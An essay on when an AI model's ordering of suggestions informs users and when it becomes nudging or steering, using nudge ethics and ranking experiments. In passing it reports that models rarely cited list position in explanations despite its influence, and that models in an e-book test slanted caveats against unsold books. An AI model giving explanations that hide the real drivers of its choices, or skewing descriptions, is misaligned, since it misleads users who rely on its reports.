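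Averaging results from both orders doesn't reveal what a model would choose if order had no effect. *A Cue's Hidden Price* tested the sentence "Only a few left in stock." When the product with this sentence came first, GPT-4o chose it at least half the time until it cost 6.1% more than its rival. When it came second, the limit was 0.9%. The midpoint of these two figures is 3.5%, but pooling all the trials gave 1.6%. The pooled figure describes GPT-4o's behaviour when both orders are equally common, but a real shop may always use the same order.

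Asking the model to explain its choice takes much less computation, but the explanation may leave out position. In the hotel experiment, the models' stated reasons broadly matched what influenced their choices, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But list position appeared in at most 0.7% of their explanations, even though it accounted for about 4% of the total influence on their choices. The hotel's brand appeared in 55% of one model's explanations but accounted for only 2% of the influence across the panel.

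An auditor cannot shuffle the options when the assistant comes up with them itself, because there is no list to rearrange. The best they can do is ask the question many times and count how often each suggestion comes first. If a television series comes first every time, ahead of language lessons, the order is stable, but that could be only because the model's training data contained more about television.

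## When does a ranking give the user information?

When an assistant lists the series above the novel and the language lesson, the user can take the order to mean that the assistant judges the series best for their request. If they are right, leaning toward the first suggestion is sensible, because they have learned something from a source that compared the options, much as they would from a friend or a librarian.

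A user who takes the first option to be the best is sometimes right, but a model's order for two similar options may reflect only which one it read first. How much weight the user should give first place depends on what the order is meant to rank and how often it is correct.

### Defaults as recommendations

Some of the best evidence that people infer messages from how options are arranged comes from research on defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on defaults in organ donation and retirement saving.

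When people played the role of policymaker, those who were willing to donate their organs, and who thought others ought to, were more likely to choose a default that made everyone a donor unless they opted out. Other participants inferred that a policymaker who chose this default was more likely to be a donor and to think that people ought to donate. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that people stick with defaults partly because they infer the policymaker's views from them.

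A ranking could work in the same way. If readers know that whoever makes the list tends to put favourites on top, they can take first place as a recommendation.

But people who set defaults don't always use them to express a view. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes an experiment in which Margaret Neale and three colleagues found that, contrary to a common assumption, people trying to influence others don't always set defaults to suit their aims. They named this result "default neglect". People can learn little about someone's opinion from a default that person set without much thought.

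People may also infer a message where there is none. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* repeated the work of McKenzie and colleagues with 602 Americans and added a condition with no default, and participants still drew conclusions about what the policymaker thought. This is a particular problem for an assistant, because its list must have some order, and the user can't see whether that order reflects a judgement.

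### Nudging as giving reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy takes the idea of implicit recommendation further in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, where he argues that nudges usually work by giving people reasons. A nudge is, roughly, a change in how options are presented that shifts choices without removing any of them. Levy disagrees with critics who say that nudges bypass people's reasoning, and with the many defenders who accept this but say that some such influence is unavoidable.

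He defines a reason as a consideration that counts for or against an action or a belief. A mental process is reasoning if its function is to respond to such considerations according to their real force. By this definition, reasoning can be quick and unconscious.

Levy tests the argument on ballot order, which looks like the worst case for it. Another philosopher, John Doris, uses ballot order to show that people often act on things they would not accept as reasons. Few voters would defend their choice by saying that the candidate's name came first. Australians have to number every candidate, and they call numbering them straight down the page a "donkey vote". By one estimate, donkey votes make up 0.7% of all votes.

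Levy replies that voters probably take the first name as an implicit recommendation. He credits this idea to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whose *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* objects to justifying nudges by claiming that people are irrational. Following a recommendation is usually reasonable. A diner who orders the dish the waiter suggests isn't making a mistake, even if they might never have chosen it otherwise. The same habit misleads voters because officials often draw the ballot order by lot. Levy concludes that these voters are still reasoning, but from misleading information, like someone who believes a lie.

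Levy makes the same argument about a study of lung specialists. When the researchers described a patient, 54% of the specialists said they would order a CT scan. When the researchers said that a scan had already been ordered but not yet done, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the gap to bias, reasoning that only the patient's condition should matter. Levy points out that another doctor's decision is evidence about the patient's condition. This is a good answer, though some of the specialists may have been reluctant to overrule a colleague.

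Levy also notes that ballot order has the most influence on voters who know the least. People should likewise rely on a weak recommendation when they have little else to go on. But the same pattern would appear if uninformed voters were only saving effort, and Levy accepts that some donkey voters number the list in order because it is easy and they don't care who wins.

His account also fits only some of the ways position works. A traveller who never scrolls down to the twentieth hotel has not received a recommendation against it. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer argues that a nudge triggers a disposition to decide by a particular shortcut, and describes a related worry that this undermines the person's ability to reason well. A user might treat first place as reason enough to choose the series and never read the sentence about the language lesson that would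 have changed their mind.

### Conduits, editors and advisers

If an order is a message, it should be possible to say when the message is false. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann worked out an answer for search engines in *Speech Engines* (2014). He begins with two theories that dominated the legal debate about Google and shows how they differ on the case of Foundem, a British price-comparison site that complained Google had pushed it far down the results.

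According to the conduit theory, a search engine is like a telephone line. Its job is to connect websites with their audience, and the right order depends on facts about the websites. Foundem should win if its site is better than those ranked above it. According to the editor theory, a search engine is like a newspaper choosing its front page. The order is the company's own opinion, so on this theory Foundem has no case.

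Grimmelmann objects that both theories treat users as a passive audience. He proposes treating a search engine as an adviser. The user describes a goal, and the search engine looks for ways to meet it and returns what it finds. This theory puts users' interests ahead of those of websites and search engines, and it lets users decide what their interests are.

On the adviser theory, no website has a right to first place, because users want different things. But Google would be deceiving its users if it put one site first while knowing that most of them would prefer another. It is usually impossible to prove that a site is not the most relevant, but one can, at least in principle, prove that the search engine didn't believe it was. Grimmelmann compares this with credit ratings, which courts can seldom show to be wrong. Some courts have still let investors sue agencies for issuing ratings the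 agencies themselves did not believe.

*Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), a short summary on the blog Laboratorium, concludes that preventing dishonesty is a basis for regulating search engines, but disagreement about the right results is not.

Tushnet (2013), in notes from a conference discussion of the theory, records the objection that an adviser is hardly different from a conduit once everyone accepts that no perfectly unbiased result exists. Another objection is that the theory depends heavily on trust. If trust is enough to create a legal duty of loyalty, it is hard to say who would not have one, and the notes include the question of whether the review site Yelp would have one too.

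These objections matter more for the law than for deciding whether a list is informative. On the second question, the theory's main weakness is that an honest ranking can still be uninformative. Grimmelmann's test compares the order with what the ranker believes, and a search company has records of which results satisfied its users. An AI model that put a hotel first because it read about that hotel first may have no separate belief to compare with the order. The order would then be neither honest nor dishonest, and the user would learn nothing from it.

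### How much first place should count

Suppose a user is choosing between the series and the novel and thinks each is equally likely to be better. The assistant puts the better option first 70% of the time, whichever it is. If it puts the series first, the user should think there is a 70% chance that the series is better.

Now suppose the user already had good reason to think the novel was 80% likely to be better, perhaps because they loved the author's last book. The assistant still puts the series first. Out of 100 users with the same evidence, the series would be better for 20, and the assistant would put it first for 14 of them (70%). The novel would be better for the other 80, and the assistant would wrongly put the series first for 24 of them (30%). The series therefore comes first for 38 users and is the better choice for 14 of those, or about 37%.

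First place has raised the chance that the series is better from 20% to about 37%, so the ranking has given the user information. But the novel is still more likely to be better, so the user should keep their original pick. A user who follows the list regardless gives it too much weight and would be right 70% of the time, while one who sticks with their own judgement would be right 80% of the time.

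The table shows how far first place should move users with different starting opinions.

| User's initial chance that the first-listed option is better | After seeing the order, if the assistant is right 70% of the time | If it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 40% | 61% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 79% |
| 20% | 37% | 69% |
| 10% | 21% | 50% |

With two options, a user should switch to the one the assistant ranks first only if the assistant's accuracy is higher than the user's confidence in their own choice. Someone who is 80% sure that a novel is the better option should switch only if the assistant is right more than 80% of the time.

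The calculation assumes that the assistant and the user make mistakes independently. If the user is confident in the novel because of its reviews, and the assistant read the same reviews, its agreement adds little. The user can also go wrong by counting the assistant's opinion twice. An assistant that puts the series first will often describe it more warmly too, and a user who treats the ranking and the description as separate endorsements would raise their confidence from 50% to 84% instead of 70%.

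### What the user needs to know

To get information from a ranking, the user has to know what the order is based on. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* gives the example of a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, and says that people learn nothing from this about how healthy the food is. Levy might answer that they learn what the cafeteria recommends. But a customer who knows only that can't tell whether the salad is there because it is healthy, because it is profitable or because it has to be sold that day.

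The ranker also has to be reliable on that criterion, and its average accuracy can hide big differences between cases. Suppose an assistant ranks two options correctly 90% of the time when one is clearly better, but only 50% of the time when they are close. If half of all cases are close, it is right 70% of the time overall. A user should then be 90% confident that the first option is better in the clear cases and 50% confident in the close ones, but the list looks the same in both. The assistant could show which case it is by adding a few words, such as "there's little between these two."

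Finally, the user has to be able to give the order only the weight it deserves. This is hard for someone who has read only the first suggestion, because they have nothing to compare it with. It is also hard when the first description has influenced how they read the rest without their noticing.

### Telling people the order is random

These conditions suggest a test in which researchers shuffle the options, tell people that the order is random, and see whether they still favour the first one. Any remaining preference for it cannot be a response to information in the order, because a random order contains none.

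Suppose an assistant lists three equally good suggestions in its usual order, and 55% of users pick the first. When it shuffles the suggestions and tells users so, 40% pick the first. Chance alone would give 33%, so the advantage of first place falls from 22 points to 7. The remaining 7 points must come from something other than users taking the order as a sign of quality.

The test is useful because several causes can produce the same choices. *Default pull* lists four reasons why people stay with a default: they don't pay attention, giving it up feels like a loss, switching takes time or money, or they infer that someone had a reason for setting it. Only the last reason would disappear if people learned that a coin toss had set the default.

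The 15 points that disappeared are harder to interpret. Some users may have taken the usual order as a recommendation and dropped that assumption. Others may have read the whole list more carefully because they knew the order was no help. Treating the order as a recommendation therefore explains at most those 15 points. The drop also doesn't show that users gave the order the right weight, since they can trust a ranking far more than its accuracy justifies.

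The remaining 7 points aren't necessarily a mistake either, because a user who takes the first suggestion that sounds good saves some reading and may lose very little.

The experiments on hotels, ballots and e-books come close to this test, but nobody told the travellers or the readers that the order was random, and many voters probably don't know it either. The first e-book's advantage could therefore come partly from readers wrongly inferring that its position was informative.

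### Is "more valuable" like "cheaper"?

A user can check whether one hotel is cheaper than another by comparing prices. The claim that a language lesson would be a better use of their evening seems different, and it is unclear whether an assistant can be right about it 70% of the time.

Grimmelmann distinguishes two kinds of opinion. A normative opinion expresses the speaker's own tastes and values, as when the critic Dale Peck called Rick Moody the worst writer of his generation. A descriptive opinion is a claim about an uncertain fact, such as a forecast that tomorrow will be sunny in Los Angeles. Users' opinions about which websites are relevant to them are normative, while a search engine's are descriptive because they predict what users will find relevant.

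An American court missed this in *Search King v. Google*, a case about a company whose site Google had marked down. The court said that rankings are subjective because every search engine uses a different algorithm and gets a different result. Grimmelmann replies that people also use different methods to estimate how many jellybeans would fill a stadium, but there is still a right answer.

The best case for trusting an assistant about value starts from the fact that "You will be glad you did the lesson" is a prediction about the user, which can be right or wrong. The assistant may know more than the user about what an option is like. People learn much of what they know about worthwhile ways to spend time from others, and someone who refused all such advice would be left with the things they had already tried. Grimmelmann gives the example of a teenager who is still working out who he is.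 His goals aren't fixed yet, and he needs to hear about ways of living that he could not have named in advance.

The case against is partly practical, because the user finds out what the lesson was like only by spending the evening on it, and never finds out what the series would have been like instead. The advice may also affect their verdict, since a person who expected a worthwhile evening may be more inclined to call it one. Clicks are not conclusive evidence either. Grimmelmann notes that people misreport their long-term goals and click on promising results that turn out to be worthless. An assistant could therefore appear to be right 70% of the time because it is good at predicting what people will pick.

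Calling one option "more valuable" also combines facts about the options with a decision about what matters. Suppose the series scores 9 out of 10 for rest and 2 for learning, and the lesson scores 2 for rest and 9 for learning. If rest counts for 70% of the total, the series scores 6.9 and the lesson 4.1. If learning counts for 70%, those totals are reversed. An assistant could be right about all four scores and still put the wrong option first because it chose weights the user doesn't share.

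When the user has said that they want to rest, "the series is best" is much like "this hotel is cheaper". It can be wrong, but the user knows what it means. If the assistant instead decides how much each criterion counts, first place mostly reflects what the assistant favours. That can still be useful, as a friend's opinion would be, but the user shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

Some philosophers would object even to reliable advice about value, because they think a person should understand why something is good, and accepting someone else's verdict doesn't provide that understanding. This objection seems stronger for moral questions and judgements about art than for choosing how to spend an ordinary evening at home, where most people would happily take a good tip. But it has more force as the choice gets bigger. Grimmelmann quotes Eric Schmidt, then the head of Google, as wanting Google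 to answer questions like "What shall I do tomorrow?" and "What job shall I take?". Grimmelmann thinks that a search engine that took over such decisions would no longer be helping people lead self-directed lives, however satisfied they were.

### Readers who never learn the criterion

One objection is that most people never find out what a ranking is based on. Grimmelmann describes someone who searches for a 42-inch television and assumes the first result must be the cheapest because it is first. He cites research showing that people trust search engines but understand very little about how they work. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* suggests that readers fill this gap with their own guesses. If they do, an unexplained order can mislead them even when the ranker is honest.

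One reply is that people can learn to rely on a source without knowing how it works. Few people understand weather forecasting, but they can see whether it rained. People can learn this way when they often make the same kind of choice and soon find out how it turned out, as with films, but not when choosing a mortgage or a career, where a person may get one result in twenty years and nothing to compare it with.

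The criterion for a ranking is often easy to supply. A user who asks for the cheapest flight has already given it. If the request is vague, the assistant can state its reason, for example "I put the series first because you said you were tired." The user can then accept that reason or say they would rather learn something. This helps only if the stated reason is the real one. In the hotel experiment, the models almost never mentioned list position, even when it had influenced their choice.

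A user who can't find out the criterion should trust the order less, but needn't ignore it. Suppose they think the order is equally likely to follow what they care about, in which case it is right 70% of the time, or something unrelated, in which case it is right half the time. Overall, it is right 60% of the time, so it should raise an undecided user's confidence in the first of two options from 50% to 60%. A user who was already more than 60% sure of the other option should keep it. If the hidden criterion is a commission, and the options that pay most are usually worse, the order could be right less than half the time, and the user would do better to choose the second option.

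## When does a ranking become a nudge, and when does it become steering?

Users have to work out how much to trust a ranking. The people who build an assistant know that users will pick whatever comes first more often than its merits explain, and they have to decide what to do with that knowledge.

Almost any deliberate order is a nudge in the broad sense, because it predictably shifts choices while leaving every option available. Steering, more narrowly, means ordering options to move a person toward an outcome that someone else has chosen, using criteria the person did not ask for or cannot see. Most arguments about where acceptable influence ends were made about cafeterias and pension plans, and some of them change when the list comes from an assistant that can talk.

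### Some order has to exist

In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who coined the term "nudge", imagine a cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food influences what customers choose. She could pick the order she thinks would make customers best off, pick one at random, or pick the one that would make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein admit that the first option is paternalistic, but ask whether anyone would recommend the others. They argue that because the director cannot avoid influencing people, she may as well help them.

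Thaler and Sunstein call a policy paternalistic if it aims to influence people's choices in a way that makes those people better off. It is also libertarian if people are free not to go along with it. People's own choices don't always make them better off, because they sometimes make choices they would change if they had complete information, unlimited mental capacity and perfect willpower.

In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz present the effect of food order in a cafeteria as a hypothetical example. The real evidence in the 2003 paper is about pensions. At one company, the share of new employees who joined the savings plan rose from 49% to 86% when the company enrolled everyone who did not opt out. Order also affects choices of hotels and election candidates, so the premise that some influence is unavoidable looks sound.

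If some order must exist, at least one order must be permissible, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. It doesn't follow, though, that any particular order is permissible. A taxi driver, for example, has to take some route, but that doesn't entitle him to take the one that passes his brother's restaurant.

Thaler and Sunstein also argue that a helpful order is better than a random or harmful one. But a random order is sometimes reasonable, as the ballot lotteries in California and Texas show. A state official who sincerely believed that one candidate would be best for voters could use the cafeteria director's reasoning to put that name first, and most people would call that an abuse of office. Whether an order chosen for people's benefit is better than a lottery depends on whether the person arranging the options should be deciding what is best for them.

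In a longer article, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) add the most obvious alternative to the director's three. The director could give customers what he or she thinks they would choose on their own. They say anti-paternalists would favour this, but that it is harder than it looks. If the arrangement strongly affects what customers select, they may have no settled preference for the director to follow.

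Sunstein and Thaler limit their claim that influence is unavoidable to a certain range of options. Most people would not want to save 99% of their income, and Sunstein and Thaler accept that no framing would change that. An assistant can often tell where the range ends from what the user has said. A request for "something fun tonight" rules out ranking by educational value, though it doesn't settle whether a series should come before a novel. The unavoidability argument therefore covers only the choices that the request leaves open.

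The argument that something has to come first also covers less of an assistant's influence than it seems to. The assistant doesn't have to spend four sentences on its favourite and six words on the others. In the e-book experiment, this avoidable sales talk changed far more choices than first place did.

Thaler and Sunstein recognise this distinction in their cafeteria example. The director could go beyond choosing the order of the food and put the desserts in another room, so that diners have to get up for them. They defend that too, but on the grounds that some diners would welcome the help with self-control. This defence needs evidence that people want the help, and the fact that food must go somewhere doesn't provide it.

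Finally, the assistant could ask users what they want. Thaler and Sunstein reply to a similar suggestion about pensions that forcing people to choose is itself paternalistic, because many would rather not choose. This is a reasonable objection to an employer requiring a completed form, but it has much less force against the question "Do you want to rest, or would you like to learn something?", which a user can answer in one word or ignore.

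### Shaping choices on purpose

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied to Thaler and Sunstein in a 2010 essay, quoted in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018). They distinguish freedom, the alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, the control a person has over their own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge barely affects freedom. But if it influences people by means other than rational persuasion, their actions partly reflect the designer's tactics and not only their own view of the options.

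To show that a gentle influence can be worse than a rule, they imagine a government flashing an effective subliminal message, "Brush your teeth!", during television programmes. A person who brushes his teeth because of the message doesn't know what prompted him, whereas a driver who resents the seat belt law still knows why she is buckling up.

Hausman and Welch concede to Thaler and Sunstein that shaping choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. They also accept that a person's choice is arguably no less their own if similar quirks of judgement would have affected it anyway. But they insist that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another."

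Suppose 45% of users pick the language lesson when an assistant lists it first and 30% pick it when it comes last. Two assistants both list it first tonight, one because it orders the options at random and the other because its makers want more people to study. The user is equally likely to do the lesson with either assistant, so tonight's benefit or harm is the same. The effects differ over many evenings, because the random order sometimes favours the lesson and sometimes the series, while the second assistant favours the lesson every time.

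A defender of nudges could answer that the lottery is also a decision, because a company that knows its model almost always puts television first, and leaves it that way, has chosen that result too. The company is responsible for the effect, since it has measured it and can't claim not to know. But allowing an effect is different from using it. If order stopped influencing users, a company that had only left the bias alone would lose nothing it was aiming at, while a company that put the lesson first to get people to study would need another way to do that.

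However, the objection cannot be only that the ordering is intentional. An assistant that sorts flights by price because the user asked for the cheapest also orders them on purpose, but it is following the user's wishes. Hausman and Welch's argument applies when the designer's aim replaces the user's.

Hausman and Welch would prefer rational persuasion, and an assistant is better placed to offer it than a cafeteria line because it can explain itself. They admit that persuasion is never purely rational, and that an argument may succeed because of the softness of a smile. But they think trying to convince someone with facts still has a different aim from exploiting their inattention. They don't have the same worry about measures that correct for weak judgement without favouring one option, such as a cooling-off period after a purchase. The assistant's equivalents would be rotating the order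 of suggestions or asking what the user wants from the evening.

Another concern is respect. Gingerich (2015) cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who finds "an element of insult" in Sunstein's approach. A user who asked for something fun might well feel insulted to learn later that the assistant had decided they needed improving, even if they had enjoyed the lesson.

### Giving an option more prominence than it deserves

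Robert Noggle's *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018) compares two accounts of manipulation. If manipulation is a kind of pressure, making one option stand out does not seem manipulative, because nobody is pressured to take it. Noggle prefers to see manipulation as a kind of trickery. On that account, a nudge is manipulative if it makes a fact more salient than its true relevance and importance to the decision justify, but drawing attention to something both true and important is acceptable.

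This gives a usable test for descriptions, which is whether they emphasize what matters to the user. "Twenty minutes a day adds up" is true of the language lesson, and it deserves a prominent place if the user wants to speak Spanish by summer. If the user wants to have fun tonight, it is a side issue, and an assistant that spends most of its answer on it has distorted the choice without saying anything false. The models in the e-book experiment did something similar when they attached caveats mostly to the books they were not selling.

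The test works less well for order. If the series and the novel are equally good, whichever comes first still gets more attention than it deserves. Counting that as manipulation would make every list manipulative. A more sensible version would count only the extra attention the ranker could have avoided giving. The unavoidability argument would then excuse the ranker only when the items are close in quality.

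The test also needs a standard of importance. Someone who thinks that learning matters more than amusement could claim that a lesson at the top has the prominence it deserves. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account of manipulation as the most influential one. In Noggle's original version, as the paper summarises it, a manipulator leads someone to violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. On that version, a sincere believer in self-improvement who makes you want the lesson is not manipulating you, because they think you now want the right thing. The paper argues that the account "fails where it matters most".

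The trickery account is also hard to apply to AI models. If the series comes first because the training data contained more about television, nobody has tried to trick anyone, and it is unclear whether the model has any view about what the user ought to want. The account applies more easily to the company, if someone there wrote an instruction or chose a training goal to produce that ranking.

### Influence that people cannot see

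In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as covertly subverting another person's decision-making power, with hiddenness as its core feature. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people decide.

Susser and colleagues give an example close to the free evening. You love martinis but worry about your weight, and you agree that you shouldn't spend tonight drinking. Your friends know this and share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles and stay sober. Susser and colleagues say your friends have manipulated you, even though you made what you consider the better decision. Your friends hid a plan that you could otherwise have weighed in your decision, and on their account good intentions do not excuse a hidden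 criterion.

Users can see the order of a list, but they might not know the criterion behind it, who chose that criterion, or that being first makes an item more likely to be chosen. It seems reasonable to require that they can find out the criterion and who chose it. Requiring them to know about the effect of first place seems less reasonable, because it would make almost every list manipulative, including an alphabetical one.

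But openness alone may not remove the influence. In the e-book experiment, more than half of the readers who got a warning and labels still picked a sponsored book. If the warning and labels made the influence visible, then on Susser and colleagues' account these readers were swayed, perhaps by poor reasons, but not manipulated. If most readers never connected the labels with the sales talk, the influence was still partly hidden. The second reading is plausible because most of the group reported no bias.

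*Autonomy and online manipulation* disputes the claim that manipulation undermines autonomy. It argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology undermines people's autonomy needs evidence. Experiments on ranking order show that position changes what people pick, but that doesn't necessarily mean they have lost control, since a user with no strong preference may be content to pick whatever comes first.

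Philosophers have not settled these questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation invalidates consent but agree much less on how to tell whether an influence is manipulative, with nudges the clearest example of the disagreement.

### Whether people are glad afterwards

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein separate good nudges from bad ones partly by using the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, which bars a government from choosing a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. Applied to an assistant, this would rule out an order that the company would be embarrassed to explain. But a company could meet the principle with a paragraph on a help page, and a user looking at three suggestions still wouldn't know why they were in that order.

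Sunstein (2024) discusses the other test, whether a nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Welfare is the goal, and people's own judgements are good but imperfect evidence of it. He lists several problems with the test. It could refer to judgements made before the nudge or after it, and a nudge might change people's preferences so that they like an outcome they would never have sought.

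An example in Sunstein and Thaler's longer article shows how serious this is. New Jersey gave drivers a cheap insurance policy by default, without a full right to sue, and let them pay more to get that right. Only about 20% did. Pennsylvania's default was the more expensive policy with the full right to sue, and about 75% kept it. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that drivers in the two states wanted different things. Yet one method they propose for choosing a default is to pick the one that the fewest people leave. Only about 20% to 25% of drivers left the default in each state, so both defaults look successful by that method, even though they are opposites.

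Asking people whether they are glad could fail in the same way. Someone who did the lesson may be glad they did, and someone who watched the series may be just as glad. Then both orders would pass the test, and the answers would not help an assistant choose between them.

Evidence of what people want is stronger when they reach the same verdict from different starting points. Most employees who have to sign up for a pension with matching contributions eventually do, and few of those enrolled automatically ever leave, which suggests that employees want the pension. An AI company could run a similar test by listing the lesson first for half its users and the series first for the other half, then asking everyone later which they would like to see first on a similar evening. If both groups preferred the lesson, that would be evidence of what users want, but if each preferred whatever it had been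 shown first, the answers would only reflect the order. Users should also know how the order was chosen before they answer, since some of the e-book readers changed their minds when they learned which books had sponsors.

### Five questions and five lists

These disputes suggest some questions to ask about any ranking. Who chose the criterion? Did the user ask for it? Can the user see it? Would the ranking still affect the user's choice if they knew the reason for it? How easily can the user look further?

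If a ranking's effect disappears once people know the reason for the order, the effect probably depended on their not knowing. An effect that survives is harder to interpret, because people may accept the reason or may still be influenced by an item being listed first.

Now take five versions of the list with the series, the novel and the language lesson.

| Version | Who chose the criterion? | Did the user ask for it? | Can the user see it? | Would the effect survive disclosure? |
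|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated first, because the user asked for ratings | The user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked by "what would be good for me", on request | The user in general, the assistant in detail | Yes | Only if the assistant says what it means by "good" | Probably, if the user shares that idea of good |
| Lesson first, silently, for a user who asked for fun | The assistant or its maker | No | No | Probably only in part |
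| Lesson first for the same user, with the reason stated | The assistant or its maker | No | Yes | The user already knows the reason |
| Paid placement | The advertiser and the company | No | Only with a clear label | Largely, judging by the e-book experiment |

Looking further is equally easy in all five, since each answer has only three suggestions. The ease of looking further matters more when the assistant names a single option or reads the list aloud.

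The list sorted by rating is unproblematic on every account, except that in a near tie, a novel rated 4.5 will lose picks to a series rated 4.6 for no good reason. Printing the ratings deals with that.

A user who asks "what would be good for me?" is asking for the assistant's judgement, so Hausman and Welch's objection doesn't apply when the assistant gives it. The request leaves open what "good" means, though, and an assistant that takes it to mean "productive" without saying so is ranking partly on grounds the user can't see. It has then begun to steer, even though the user asked for advice. Stating the interpretation, for example "I took you to mean something restful", is enough to prevent this.

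Silently putting a lesson first for someone who asked for fun is steering. The user will probably assume the first suggestion is the most fun, which is false, and the assistant or its maker has no reason to believe it. Susser and colleagues would object to the hidden aim, Noggle to the false impression, and Hausman and Welch to the substitution of someone else's will for the user's.

This ranking comes closer to being acceptable under Thaler and Sunstein's original argument. The order aims to make the user better off, it removes no option, and users can ignore it by reading down two lines. The publicity principle counts against it, because few companies would want to announce that they put something else ahead of what people ask for. Ease of opting out is therefore not enough to make the case for a nudge, since this list is as easy to ignore as the list of ratings.

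The theories differ on cases where the assistant states its reason for a ranking. Suppose it writes, "You asked for something fun, but I've put the lesson first because I think you'd get more out of it." Susser and colleagues should not object, since the assistant hides nothing. Noggle's verdict would depend on whether the stated reason really matters to this decision. Hausman and Welch could accept the sentence as an attempt at persuasion and still object to the influence of putting the lesson first. The list is still steering, because the user did not ask for that criterion, but the steering is open and the user can refuse it by asking again for something fun.

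One way to isolate the push that comes from ranking is to keep the reason given for the lesson but move the lesson to the end. Users read most of a three-item answer, so a persuasive reason should still work there. Any extra picks the lesson gets from being first come from its position, not the argument. An assistant that suggests the series, then the novel, then "a lesson, if you'd like something that lasts longer than tonight" has given the user the same information and still answered the question. The lesson may look like an afterthought in last place, which is accurate when the user asked for fun.

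Everyone objects to a paid placement that the user can't recognise. Thaler and Sunstein's argument doesn't justify it, since they defend only orders that aim at the chooser's welfare. There is less agreement about clearly labelled placements. A clear label removes most of the objection on the hidden-influence account. On the trickery account, the placement is still too prominent unless the option would have come first anyway, because a commission gives the user no reason to prefer it. A company might answer that people accept advertisements in exchange for a free service. That is fair if they notice the advertisement and understand how it affects the advice, but most of the e-book readers did not report noticing.

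### Ranking by worth when nobody asked

The cases above assume that the request expresses what the user wants. People who favour ranking by worth doubt this. A person who asks for something fun may be asking out of habit, and years of engagement-driven feeds may have helped form that habit.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) develop the most relevant version of this view in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, a position paper revised in July 2025. They argue that today's recommender systems learn from clicks, pauses and likes. This behaviour reflects revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they happen to notice. It is a poor guide to considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. For example, many users complain about online outrage but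 still engage with posts that provoke it.

Lazar and colleagues propose recommenders built on language models that would keep a description of the user's preferences in ordinary language. Users could read and correct this description, ask why an item was recommended, and overrule the recommendation. Instructing such a system would be more like briefing a human assistant than training a feed by scrolling. They say this would allow "value-aligned nudging" in place of simply maximising revealed preferences. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) calls similar systems "Attention Guardians", which would learn what people value by talking with them.

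Some evidence suggests that people's choices can fall short by their own standards. Sunstein and Thaler describe a study in which employees saw the likely retirement income from three unlabelled investment portfolios. One was their own, and the others copied the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. An assistant that always defers to a person's first request would not help correct such mistakes. It would also keep serving habits that other companies designed their products to create, so its deference would hardly be neutral.

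The argument is most convincing when the aim comes from the user. Suppose someone told the assistant in March that they wanted to spend fewer evenings watching television, and tonight they ask for something fun. Ranking the novel above the series then serves a goal the user stated. Naked Capitalism's *A Note on the Ethics of Nudges* (2016) reports a similar view about public policy, that nudges may be useful for reaching goals citizens have agreed on beforehand. Even so, it isn't obvious that the March resolution should override what the user wants tonight, when they are tired and may have good reasons for their choice based on the day they have had.

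Without such a statement, the assistant needs its own list of what is good, and it is hard to say where that list should come from. Sunstein and Thaler set this problem aside in a footnote. They say that evidence alone will not settle whether people who marry young choose well, because the question involves contested values, and that they are not trying to say anything controversial about welfare. Pensions suit their argument because nearly everyone agrees that poverty in old age is bad, but there is no similar agreement about whether a language lesson is a better way to spend a Tuesday than watching a comedy with one's partner.

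Their account of where people choose badly doesn't help much either. They expect people to choose well when they have experience and good information, as with ice cream flavours, and worse with medical treatments or investments. Most adults have had thousands of free evenings. Self-control can still fail in familiar situations, as it does with food, but an outsider doesn't obviously know better how someone should spend an evening.

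Calling a choice a mistake requires a standard of correctness. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, notes that Thaler and Sunstein use people's own "purified" preferences as that standard, roughly what they would prefer if their reasoning had no flaws. He argues that this conflicts with behavioural economics' finding that people have no stable ranking of alternatives. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* likewise rejects the idea that each person has an inner rational self whose true preferences emerge once errors are removed. An assistant that claims to serve a user's considered aims may therefore be supplying those aims itself.

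In an earlier paper, Hausman (2018) calls it obvious that people often make bad judgements, and thinks paternalistic policies are attractive within a definable domain. But he doubts the standard for correcting people, and a ranking of evening activities by worth depends on that standard.

Scale makes any error worse. If ten million people ask the same assistant how to spend a free evening, and first place adds 7 percentage points, as it did in the e-book experiment, then listing the lesson first leads about 700,000 more people to choose it. A friend who loves languages influences only a few people, and their other friends recommend other things. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* describes a political version of this worry. Critics say that nudges are harder to control than taxes or legal requirements because they are less conspicuous, so a government that uses them gains uncontrolled power over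 its citizens. A company's assistant is under even less democratic control than a government is.

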